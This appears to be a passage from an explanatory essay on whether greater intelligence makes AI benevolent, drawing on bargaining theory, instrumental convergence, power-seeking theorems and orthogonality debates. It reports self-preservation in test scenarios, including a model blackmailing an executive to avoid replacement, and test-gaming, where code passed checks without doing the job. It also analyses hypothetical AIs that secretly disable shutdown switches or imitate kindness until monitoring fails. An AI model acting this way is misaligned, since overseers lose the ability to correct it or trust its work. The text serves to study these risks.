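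A computer program comparing these numbers would make the same choices as a frightened person. It would need some reason to count its own destruction as a bad outcome, but it wouldn't need to feel anything.

### Why clear-headed states fight

War between states is puzzling because it wastes things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units. The stronger would win the whole territory 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from a war, and the weaker can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 units is therefore better for both than a war. Fearon gives three possible reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on one.

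One explanation is that leaders have private information about their strength or determination, and reasons to misrepresent it. If the weaker state thinks its rival would win only 30% of the time, it expects 60 units from a war and will offer at most 40. The stronger state won't accept less than 50. It can say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak state would say that too. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the Russians badly underestimated Japan's army. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and revealing how Japan planned to win might have made winning harder.

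Greater intelligence could ease this problem. Better analysts might have judged Japan's strength from evidence that is hard to fake. But a more intelligent state still has a reason to bluff and can also do it better.

Another answer is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. This can make a declining state attack before its rival grows stronger. Suppose a territory produces 100 units this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war keeps everything it produces from then on. The declining state would win 70% of the time now but only 20% next year, and each side loses 15 units by fighting, whoever wins. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 units. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer it at most 100 units this year. Next year the rival need only offer 5, because the declining state could then expect only that much from a war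 (0.2 × 100 − 15). Peace is worth at most 105 units to the declining state, so it fights.

Both sides would have done better if the declining state had received 70 units each year, for a total of 140. Its rival would have received 60 instead of the 45 it can expect from war. But nobody can make the rival keep this promise once it is strong. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and needn't fear an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

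A large advantage from a surprise attack causes a similar problem. If whichever state attacks first has a 75% chance of winning the 100-unit territory, and loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, each state expects 65 units from attacking first, and no division can give both of them 65. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often that large, and says leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914. But smaller advantages can still make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both states would accept.

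Intelligence alone can't solve these problems of trust, because both sides can see the better deal and still be unable to rely on it. Clever people might design inspections or institutions that make promises enforceable. Machines might also have another option. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests that agents able to change their own goals could make keeping their promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Human leaders can't let others inspect their minds in this way. But this solution depends on transparency, so an extremely intelligent machine that nobody could inspect would be no easier to trust.

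The third answer is that some things can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually offer something else in exchange. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, gives the example of a holy site and notes that rivals could even draw lots for it. Intelligence probably helps most here, since negotiators mainly need to think of a better arrangement and persuade their own side to accept it. The essay also applies Fearon's theory to rivalry over advanced AI and finds that problems of trust are the greater danger. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI is in much the same position as the declining state.

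Fearon leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who profit from wars while other people die in them. He thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice. Making those leaders more intelligent wouldn't help much, because from their own point of view they haven't made a mistake.

### Different ends, similar means

All these calculations assume that the players want to survive and want the things in dispute. Humans evolved to have such wants. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any advanced AI would develop similar tendencies, even if nobody built them in, unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

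Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals help achieve so many different final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, so he can't assume that an agent's final goals are ones a human would recognise. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

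Such a machine will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to avoid anything that might switch it off. This looks like fear, even though the machine has no wish to live for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a version with a different goal would calculate fewer digits. This looks a little like ego, since the machine behaves like someone who can't bear correction. It can calculate faster with more computers and energy, so it has a reason to acquire them, which looks like greed.

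Even a modest goal could have this effect. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has no other use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge that we feel and sometimes overcome with willpower. He says most people fill in their tax returns because failing to would cause trouble with nearly everything else they want, and nobody would call that a drive. A machine could protect itself for the same kind of reason.

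Bostrom also gives several limits. An agent may have reason to change its goals if this makes others willing to deal with it. It may not want more intelligence if thinking takes a lot of resources, and his example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. It may gain little by competing for resources against equally powerful rivals. He accepts that a machine calculating pi could promote human welfare as long as this was the best way to get more digits. But it would destroy humanity if that became a better way, and until then it could have a perfect record, like Kant's accountant who is honest to keep her job.

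### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove part of Bostrom's informal argument mathematically. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function sets the reward it receives in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible reward.

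They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it, roughly, by how well an agent starting from a given state could do on average across many reward functions.

A small example shows why power tends to be useful. An agent can either be switched off for good or go to one of three rooms and stay there for ever. If it maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, it will choose the destination with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four destinations in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of these, so the agent avoids it in the other 18. With a thousand rooms, the agent would accept shutdown in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

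Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of final destinations contains a copy of another set plus something more, the optimal policy leads to the larger set for most ways of rearranging the rewards. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Most ways of assigning rewards, even those unrelated to the game's usual score, make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

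The theorems don't depend on any assumption about emotions, and this counters the objection that people expect machines to resist shutdown only because they project human feelings onto them. But the theorems do depend on other strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in a finite world that it can fully observe, and the results about shutdown concern agents that care about the distant future as much as the present. The results also hold for most possible arrangements of rewards, but developers don't choose among these at random. Turner and colleagues admit that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that even superhuman systems rarely behave optimally.

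Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption that agents choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that similar tendencies appear in many agents that don't, provided that changing an agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. The result doesn't establish which goals real systems will have.

### How strong is the tendency?

An agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that money would help him with many of his goals but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

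Suppose completing a trillion digits is worth 100 to the machine calculating pi. It has a 60% chance of finishing if people can switch it off and a 90% chance if it secretly disables the switch. If it has no other goals, it disables the switch, because doing so has an expected value of 90 rather than 60. But if it also counts deceiving people as a loss of 40, disabling the switch is worth only 50, so it leaves the switch alone, even though the switch interferes with its work just as much as before.

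Thorstad adds that even an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to be catastrophic. He hopes to be paid every month, for example, but few people who hope for that also want to rule the world. An argument from instrumental convergence to the end of human control must show that agents will want power so much that they would accept this result, and he thinks the arguments he examines, including Turner and colleagues' theorems, don't show it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that the usefulness of self-preservation supports a prediction of catastrophic resistance to shutdown only with substantial further assumptions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point and compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

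In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues against the thesis even on its own terms. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. For every set of desires that favours staying alive, another favours dying by the same margin, so we can't predict that she will protect herself in such a choice.

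This result weakens Bostrom's point less than it seems to, because that point is mainly about agents that have later choices to prepare for. When Gallow turns to series of choices, he finds that Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance and options that give her more choices later. In some decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. If each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

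But Gallow doesn't think a preference for more choices amounts to a survival instinct. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many more choices, randomly selected desires will usually favour pulling the trigger. The example is contrived, but it shows that the prediction depends on the agent's situation. Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false", though he accepts that the tendencies he found may give some reason to worry.

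Another objection is that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about the moment the goal changes, but less convincing about planning. A machine whose goal today is to compute digits of pi can foresee that a change of goal tomorrow would mean fewer digits, and act today to prevent it.

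Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results. If one position offers everything another does and more, agents with random goals will tend to choose it. In most real choices, though, each option opens some possibilities and closes others.

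One of his proofs compares two kinds of power, and nobody can say which is more attractive without knowing something about the agent's ends. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first power, because it then gets something it likes with certainty instead of five times in six. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because that outcome's chance is then one half instead of one third.

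Tarsney thinks the prediction is much stronger for an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power could achieve almost any ends very well, so it would be tempted to seize it unless it already expected a good outcome or would have to give up a lot to try. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many powerful rivals. A very capable agent could therefore have reasons to seize power that a weaker one with the same ends would lack.

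A person can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. They all have absolute power. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way.

An agent might also behave greedily without working out that greed is useful. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies could produce such behaviour, much as evolution does. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they may earn more, and other companies may copy them. After many rounds, the most common systems could be selfish and hard to switch off, even though nobody planned this. But competition can also favour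 trustworthy systems, since customers have reason to avoid an AI that might deceive them. Which effect is stronger will depend on how easily customers and regulators can detect misconduct.

### Emotion-like patterns in language models

The pi machine has no emotions by stipulation. Today's language models are different because developers first train them to predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people. An angry customer doesn't write like a satisfied one, so a model that represents a writer's emotions will make better predictions. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. They can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people.

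Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern characteristic of each emotion.

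The researchers varied the painkiller dose that a user said they had taken and kept the rest of the message the same. The "afraid" pattern became stronger as the dose rose towards a dangerous level, so the patterns weren't just responses to emotional words.

The patterns also affected what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then ranked its preferences with chess-style Elo scores. When they artificially strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity, that activity's score rose by 212 points on average. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%.

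Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes how emotion patterns in the model affect misconduct. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Anthropic adds that the released version rarely behaves like this.

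The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while the "desperate" pattern pushed it towards cheating, so people can't tell from a model's calm tone whether such a pattern is influencing it.

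Artificially strengthening a pattern shows that it can change behaviour, not how often it does so in ordinary use. But the "desperate" pattern also grew stronger without any interference, as the model reasoned about its deadline and decided on blackmail. The online essay *When emotion descriptors fail* describes related research by Wang and colleagues, who traced parts of language models that help produce emotional expression.

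None of this shows that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues say the patterns don't imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. They also found no lasting internal mood. The patterns mostly follow the emotions relevant to the next bit of text, including those of characters in a story, though the model can use earlier text to keep track of someone's emotional state.

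Even so, the research weakens the argument that AI is safe because it lacks human drives. A system can have something that affects its behavior in some of the ways fear does, whether or not it feels afraid. It might also learn something like sympathy from human text, and so may acquire some human restraints as well as human faults. The "loving" pattern, for example, became active when a user was sad, before and during the model's kind reply.

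Weakening an emotion-like pattern can make a model behave worse. When the researchers weakened the "nervous" pattern, the model blackmailed people more often. Anthropic suggests that the model may have lost some of its hesitation, as the hot-tempered nephew might if he became less afraid of being caught.

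## Would a more intelligent mind find out what is right and do it?

Fear of getting caught stops some people from doing wrong, but people also avoid an act because they think it is wrong. A highly intelligent machine might do the same if its intelligence led it to discover what is right and that discovery moved it to act. J. Storrs Hall takes roughly this view in *Beyond AI*, arguing that humans have become morally better by becoming smarter. He expects AIs to go further because they won't have our animal heritage.

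A machine could be an excellent judge of right and wrong without caring about either. But many people seem to assume, without any argument, that a more intelligent mind would know what is right and do it. According to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people infer from a machine's intelligence that it is good at moral questions and that it wants to behave morally.

### The hopeful argument step by step

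The argument needs four claims, and each depends on a disputed position in philosophy.

| Claim | Position it needs | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants | Moral realism | Anti-realists, including those who think moral judgements only express attitudes |
| A sufficiently intelligent mind will discover these truths | Intelligence gives access to moral truth | Moral sceptics, and people who think moral insight also takes feeling or a good upbringing |
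| Anyone who judges an act right has some motive to do it | Motivational internalism | Externalists, who think the motive comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to be good |
| That motive outweighs every other | A strong form of internalism, close to Socrates' view | Anyone who thinks people can knowingly do wrong |

The last claim matters because someone can be drawn towards justice and still want something else more, like Anselm's fallen angel.

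*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers as a rough measure of support for moral realism and for internalism, the view that judging an act to be right brings with it a motive to do it. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which other motives can outweigh the moral one, or on which it appears only in those who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

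Even someone who finds each claim plausible should be less sure of the conclusion. If you are 80% confident of each claim in the table, assuming the ones above it are true, your confidence in all four should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the argument fails, a superintelligent machine could still be good, but its intelligence wouldn't guarantee it.

### Hume on reason and desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that knowledge alone can move anyone to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason discovers only facts and logical or mathematical relations. A merchant who adds up his accounts learns what he owes, but this leads him to pay only if he wants to settle his debts, keep his customers or stay out of prison. Reason can't give him his ultimate ends, though it can show him how to get what he wants and correct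 a desire that rests on a false belief, such as a craving for a fruit that turns out to taste awful.

Hume accepted that it isn't "contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger. He thought people do care about others, because they have moral feelings, especially sympathy. But on his view, a being without such feelings wouldn't acquire them by getting better at reasoning.

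Followers of Kant reply that reason can judge ends as well as means. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave one of the best examples for this view. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He understands exactly what the agony will be like and makes no mistake in arranging it, yet his preference seems irrational.

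Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the man could still be superb at predicting, planning and choosing means, which is what Bostrom calls intelligence. If rationality requires more than that, a machine could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can be far along one axis and anywhere on the other. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

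Hume's theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have moral beliefs that motivate it, but also have other desires strong enough to override them. It might be highly intelligent but never acquire those beliefs, perhaps because it lacks some faculty needed to understand morality fully. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. To refute the thesis, someone would have to show that intelligence brings moral knowledge and that the resulting motive always outweighs other desires.

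The thesis concerns what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical systems. His theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to predict its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The formula works with any reward, and the agent will pursue each one equally well.

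None of this makes a hostile machine likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a much stronger one, which exaggerates the danger. That criticism is fair when people do this. The thesis equally allows a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, though Bostrom warns that it might be hard to build. But the modest claim is enough to answer Gawdat, who says that AI will "by definition" have our best interests in mind.

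Whether intelligence and good goals tend to go together depends on how people build the machines. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for some results and training makes it better at getting the reward. Developers can train a sophisticated system to pursue almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles endlessly for points instead of playing the game properly, and getting better at earning points didn't change their goal.

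Dung admits that this is evidence about fairly narrow systems. Perhaps only certain rewards can produce an agent that handles a wide range of real-world problems, in which case its abilities would limit what goals it could have. This would support the hopeful argument only if the remaining goals were good.

### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

A more intelligent agent might become kind without discovering any moral truth. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider whether such an agent might be kind because kindness serves its interests, because it has adopted a lasting disposition to be kind, or because it has come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that without deliberate design and the right conditions, each of these routes is insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI.

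Being kind is in an agent's interest when others can reward kindness and punish its absence. Suppose an AI would gain 100 units by breaking an agreement but lose 500 if people caught it. If the chance of getting caught is 40%, its expected loss is 200, which is more than it would gain, so it keeps the agreement. If it becomes clever enough to lower that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to 25, and it benefits from breaking the agreement. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's argument that this sort of kindness depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans may not be able to do this to a superintelligence. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an online encyclopedia entry that Fox edited, an AI has these reasons to be kind only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is.

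People find it hard to fake friendliness for years, so the surest way to seem trustworthy is often to be trustworthy. An AI might likewise adopt real kindness while it still needed human partners, and that disposition could last after it stopped needing them. But the AI would have a reason to adopt it only if people could tell real kindness from an imitation, and a more intelligent AI could probably imitate kindness better. If people couldn't tell the difference, imitation would bring the same benefits and leave the AI free to stop later.

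The remaining route is the most attractive, because no one would need to watch an AI that valued human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes change in this way, as when a boy who first visits his grandfather for pocket money comes to visit because he loves him. LessWrong's entry calls this a Kantian shift and describes it as unlikely in a powerful AI, which, like the machine calculating pi, would have a reason to protect its present goals.

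That reply treats the shift as a decision. The boy never decided to love his grandfather, or considered whether doing so would earn him more pocket money. An AI's goals might also change without its choosing, since developers can alter them through further training. So the entry gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately make itself kind, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become kind. It also gives no reason to think such a change would come from the AI's intelligence.

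### Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think people who fear superintelligence misunderstand the word. In their account, the first premise of the usual argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival.

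Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise that AI could escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The premise that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal without questioning it. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. Gawdat's argument that AI will be good has the same fault.

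Müller and Cannon use a foot soldier and a general to illustrate two kinds of intelligence. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may realise that it's better to lose this battle to win the war. They think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity. A program that only chooses moves in the board game Go is harmless. It becomes dangerous if it can reason about more than the board and realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But if it can think of that, they ask, why can't it also think that robbing banks hurts people, or that some things matter more than winning at Go?

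The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it can. A superintelligent machine could consider any thought that humans can without accepting it. More intelligent people are less likely to believe that the moon consists of green cheese, because intelligence also helps them reject falsehoods. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "better" would mean "leads to more wins at Go". In that sense, "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is false, and the machine would reject it because it reasons well.

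Häggström gives a similar account of reflection on goals. In his example, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it unless it took up ecosystem preservation, and promised 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, but it would then be giving up its goal for the sake of paperclips.

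This works for a machine with a single, clear final goal that settles every question. Humans aren't like that, and Müller and Cannon point out that we do reflect on our goals and revise them. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we are confused about what we want. That seems true of some people, but a woman who gives up a promotion to look after her father needn't be confused. She may have wanted both all along and had to decide which mattered more. A machine with several vague or conflicting goals would have to make similar decisions, so reflection could change its conduct a great deal. How it changed would depend on what the machine cared about at the start. Reflection might bring out a little concern for people, but only if the machine already had some.

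Moral truth could provide a standard that doesn't depend on the machine's existing goals. Häggström calls this possibility the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because he assumes that a machine can keep a goal like making paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

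There may be a possibility between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the suggestion that an AI's goals might drift as it reflects and then settle at one of a limited number of end points. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal could be an end point, while under the Tall Order only the morally correct one could. If there are several end points, developers would have to start the AI close enough to a good one. More intelligence might then improve a machine only if it began with decent goals.

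Müller and Cannon think a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. They don't conclude that AI is safe, and they acknowledge that their argument may be wrong.

### The moral expert who doesn't care

Dung makes a simpler reply to Müller and Cannon. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, so it could still be true even if a superintelligence were the best moral philosopher in the world. The superintelligence might answer "What ought I to do?" perfectly and still have no desire to act on the answer.

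Motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it, seems to rule out a mind that knows what is right but is unmoved by it. Dung thinks it rules out very little. An amoralist might teach ethics brilliantly and give excellent advice but have no motivation to do what is right. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the amoralist's statements express real moral judgements. Hare similarly thought that some people use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what others think ought to be done.

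Even if internalism is true, a machine could therefore say that killing is wrong and then kill everybody. Internalists would say that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The dispute is over what to call the machine's state of mind, and settling it wouldn't make the machine less dangerous.

Someone who accepts the hopeful argument could reply that such a machine doesn't really understand morality, and so isn't as intelligent as it seems. But that would make good motives part of the meaning of "understand", much as Gawdat makes good ends part of the meaning of "intelligence".

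### Could understanding bring caring with it?

Intelligence and moral concern could still be connected in practice, even if one can exist without the other. The American philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests that closely connected abilities let a mind learn to respond to evidence and to the morally important features of a situation. To understand people well enough to live among them, a child has to learn what they want, what hurts them and what they will resent. If the same is true of AI, developers might not be able to remove its moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

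Railton relies partly on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. But Michels found only a weak link between psychopathy and general intelligence. Psychopaths may have narrower problems, such as difficulty learning from punishment, that intelligence tests hardly measure. This would undermine Railton's hope, because it would mean that people can do well on most intellectual tasks without normal moral concern. Learning what hurts people is also as useful for harming them as for caring for them.

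The British philosopher David Pearce describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence" that could take every other being's perspective, an ability that ordinary intelligence tests don't measure. The argument that such a mind would be kind is that nobody can fully understand agony without feeling it, and anyone who feels agony wants it to stop. A mind that understood everyone's pain as vividly as its own would therefore have as much reason to relieve theirs. On this view, selfishness is partly ignorance, because a selfish person knows only one life in detail.

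Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, acknowledges that benevolence and intelligence seem at first to be independent concepts, and that a malevolent or callously indifferent superintelligence is not obviously incoherent. The paper's argument is stronger against malevolence than against indifference. A being that felt its victims' pain as its own would find cruelty very unpleasant. But a machine could predict exactly which events cause pain, and what people in pain will do, without feeling anything, so it could be highly intelligent in the ordinary sense and never become a full-spectrum mind.

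Even feeling others' pain might not be enough to make someone help. People who find others' suffering unbearable sometimes look away, which ends their own distress but not the suffering. A mind that took every perspective at once might be unable to look away. Its kindness would then come from sharing others' feelings, which is close to what Hume called sympathy, rather than from reasoning.

### Do intelligence and values develop together?

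Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks intelligence and values can't be separated in any mind that copes with the real world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from how living things make choices. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. The taste is an evaluation that also contains a prediction about what will happen if the animal swallows the berry. Evaluation and prediction evolved together because an organism needs to notice whatever affects its survival and can ignore nearly everything else.

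Heylighen argues that without values to pick out what is relevant, an intelligent agent would have far too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns can go in roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. The world is much more complicated than chess, so an AI that tried to work out how every possible action would affect its paperclip total would never get started. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

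Heylighen argues that large language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. Since most writers share ordinary moral standards, the models absorb values along with facts. A model will very probably complete "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" or something similar. If asked to design a paperclip factory, it wouldn't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

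Heylighen is right that an agent needs some way of telling what matters, but it needn't be a moral way. Chess programs estimate which positions are promising instead of examining 10⁸⁸ games, and those estimates concern only the chance of winning. A paperclip machine could similarly learn which actions usually lead to more paperclips. Heylighen's biological examples also suggest that an agent's sense of what matters needn't be moral, since he says natural selection promotes selfishness. A tiger's intelligence and values developed together, and they made it good at killing deer.

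Language models are a better case for Heylighen, because people's moral views shape what they learn. But this describes how some systems get their values, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows other combinations of intelligence and values. Human writing also contains plenty of lies, threats and revenge, and a model that learns what is plausible will also learn when those are plausible. The blackmail in Anthropic's test is hard to explain if such systems hardly ever generate unethical steps. Heylighen discusses a similar case and expects further training to prevent it, but if that training is needed, learning from human text isn't enough by itself.

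He also denies that language models care about anything in the way animals do. They don't have to keep themselves alive, so he thinks they have acquired preferences but have no values of their own. If he is right, his argument gives us reason to expect fairly decent answers from a model trained on human text, but not to expect that a more intelligent mind would become good.

### More computing power, same goal

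Some moral mistakes do come from limited reasoning, and *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes them mathematically. It distinguishes moral breadth, which is how many people, groups and relationships an agent keeps track of, from moral depth, which in the formal model is how many steps ahead the agent follows the consequences. Both require computation, so an agent with a fixed amount of computation can increase one only by reducing the other.

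In a simple version of their formula, an agent needs b + bH units of resources, where b is breadth, the number of people and relationships it tracks, and H is the number of steps it looks ahead. With 1,000 units, an agent that tracks 10 people and relationships can look 99 steps ahead, while one that tracks 100 can look only 9. With 10,000 units, an agent could track 100 and still look 99 steps ahead. So two agents who want the same outcome may disagree because one has thought about more people and the other has thought further into the future.

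Their worked example concerns an online community with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the groups. A moderator can punish only the extremists or punish the connector as well. Punishment reduces polarisation at first but also causes resentment that fades slowly. The table shows how good each option looks to the moderator. All scores are negative, so the score closer to zero is better.

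| How far ahead the moderator looks | Punish the extremists only | Punish the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead makes the worse choice and punishes the connector too, while one who looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone. Too little breadth causes the same mistake, because a moderator who groups the connector with the extremists has to treat all three alike. The limited-intelligence account fits this case well, since the short-sighted moderator means well but does harm, and more computing power would fix the mistake.

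But Kanwal and colleagues take the moral goal as given and ask only how well an agent can pursue it. Suppose a troll wants the community to be as polarised and miserable as possible, so that the lowest score is best for him. Looking two steps ahead, he punishes only the extremists, because −0.297 is lower than −0.088. This is a mistake for him, and it spares the community the worse outcome. Looking ten steps ahead, he punishes the connector as well, because he sees that this will do more damage. The extra computing power that helps the well-meaning moderator make a better decision also helps the troll do more harm.

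### When doing right is bad for humans

Even if the hopeful argument succeeds, and a superintelligent machine discovers moral truth and always acts on it, humans might not like the result. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If the moral truth were that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that contains the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so the machine would use our atoms to make hedonium. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and around a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium. A machine strictly committed to maximising pleasure would refuse, because it could produce slightly more by using our galaxy too.

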